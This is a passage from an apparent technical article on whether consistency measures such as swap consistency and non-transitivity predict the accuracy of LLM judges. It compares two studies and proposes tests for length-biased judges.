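Several orders don't necessarily mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main order of 50 cities by population placed Denver forty-first, while two of its other orders, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion. They acknowledge that errors shared between related comparisons could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the orders correspond to anything inside the models.

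A tester who finds a poor Bradley–Terry fit should look for the cause before publishing a single ranking. If the judge sometimes ranks programs by speed and sometimes by readability, asking about each criterion separately might give two rankings that both fit well. An average of the two may not match the judge's verdicts in any single run.

### Does a consistent judge rank more accurately?

SAGE argues that consistency is a good stand-in for accuracy. It compares its measures with the error rates of the same 13 judges on two benchmarks with labelled answers. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer is made to look appealing, the rank correlations were 0.80 for flips and 0.79 for changes needed. On 599 questions from RewardBench2, they were 0.89 and 0.88.

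In September 2026, Brocai and Becker reached a less favourable conclusion. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. Six small judges, four of them open-weight, compared pairs from each collection in both orders. The researchers turned each judge's verdicts into a Bradley–Terry ranking and correlated it with the human ranking. This gave 12 results, one for each judge on each collection, which they compared with several measures of consistency:

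| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap consistency, all pairs | 0.56 |
| Swap consistency, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 |
| Swap consistency, furthest quarter of pairs | 0.90 |
| Share of non-transitive triples | −0.61 |

Only the correlation for the furthest pairs was statistically significant after correction for testing several measures.

Their explanation comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. If two texts differ in strength by 0.2, the better one should win 55% of the time, so a verdict for the worse one is barely surprising and hardly changes the ranking. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for the worse one is strong evidence against the true order. Swap consistency gives both pairs the same weight. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges that erred mainly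 on close pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those that erred mainly on distant ones.

Gemma-3-4B is the extreme case. On school texts, where its swap consistency was only 22%, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the furthest quarter. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers', almost the same as the 0.69 of the much more consistent GPT-5.4-nano. When a verdict flipped, each text got one win, so the model's strong bias toward the text shown first cancelled out. The few consistent verdicts came mostly from pairs with a large difference, which was enough to separate easy texts from hard ones but not to order the texts in the middle. The more consistent Gemma-3-12B reached a correlation of 0.83.

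### Why the two studies differ

With so few judges, the two results may not differ. A correlation of 0.80 from 13 judges has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94, and one of 0.56 from 12 results has an interval of about 0 to 0.86. The second interval should be even wider, because the 12 results come from only six judges. Brocai and Becker's finding is therefore weak evidence that overall consistency is uninformative.

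The two collections also give different results. When calculated for each collection from the published figures, the correlation between overall consistency and ranking accuracy is about 0.83 for essays, in line with SAGE, and about 0.37 for school texts. Without Gemma-3-4B, the school-text correlation falls to about −0.1. The correlation between consistency on the furthest pairs and ranking accuracy is more stable, at about 0.8 for school texts and nearly 1 for essays.

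How well consistency predicts accuracy also depends on the range of judges tested. SAGE's 13 judges range from Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general ability could raise both consistency and accuracy. Five of Brocai and Becker's six judges had a swap consistency between 73% and 84%, and differences that small can't predict much about accuracy.

The choice of pairs explains more. SAGE used its easy set for the comparison with LLMBar, and the answers in that set come from models with large gaps in ability. In many of those pairs the two answers are far apart, and Brocai and Becker also found that consistency predicts accuracy for such pairs.

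They also measure accuracy against different references. SAGE's benchmarks score individual verdicts, so a flip directly lowers the score. If a flip counts as an error or half an error, part of the correlation comes from the scoring itself. Brocai and Becker score a whole ranking, in which flips on close pairs mostly average out. Ranking chat models over many questions is closer to Brocai and Becker's setting, while choosing between two programs is closer to SAGE's. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter less for code with verifiable answers and programs of clearly different quality.

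Consistency on distant pairs therefore looks like the best single measure for choosing a judge, but it requires labels, because Brocai and Becker used human ratings to find those pairs. A cheaper option is to create pairs with a large known gap, for example by pairing answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one, or programs that pass every test with programs that fail most of them.

Improving a judge's consistency doesn't guarantee a matching gain in accuracy. When Yu and colleagues removed contradictory verdicts from a judge's training data, its non-transitivity fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6%. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same rating on repeated runs 97.3% of the time, against 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, Llama's ratings correlated with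 people's at 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's.

### Consistent and wrong

No test of consistency can detect a judge that always picks the longer candidate. Length puts the candidates in a single order, so cycles can't occur and both of SAGE's measures are 0. The judge is also perfectly consistent on distant pairs, so it would get a perfect score even on the measure that worked best for Brocai and Becker. Their correlation of 0.90 comes from six real judges that responded to content at least some of the time, and it wouldn't hold for a judge like this one.

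Detecting a judge that always picks the longer answer requires information from outside the judge, which for code comes from running the programs. The tester collects pairs in which one program passes its tests and the other fails, with the working program longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the rest. The judge gets every pair in the first half right and every pair in the second half wrong. Its overall accuracy of 50% looks like guessing, so the tester should report the two halves separately. This check can be wrong when the tests miss errors, and it doesn't apply to questions of style.

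For text, the obvious check is agreement with human votes, but people also tend to vote for longer answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained simple predictors that were given only the surface form of two texts. These reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with two thirds of those votes without assessing what the answers say. Balancing the pairs by length, as *JudgeSense* did, removes the advantage of always choosing the longer answer.

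Chen and colleagues recommend a more direct test with two kinds of edit. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording or format, and change it when a small edit alters the quality being judged. Judges that kept their verdict after at least 90% of the wording and format edits did so 94.5% of the time on average, but they changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that altered quality.

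The tester could take the better and longer of two summaries and change one figure so that it contradicts the article, keeping the length the same. If that error makes it the worse summary, a judge that checks facts should switch to the other one, while a judge that goes by length will make the same choice as before. The tester needs the article, or a person who has read it, to confirm that the edit introduced an error.
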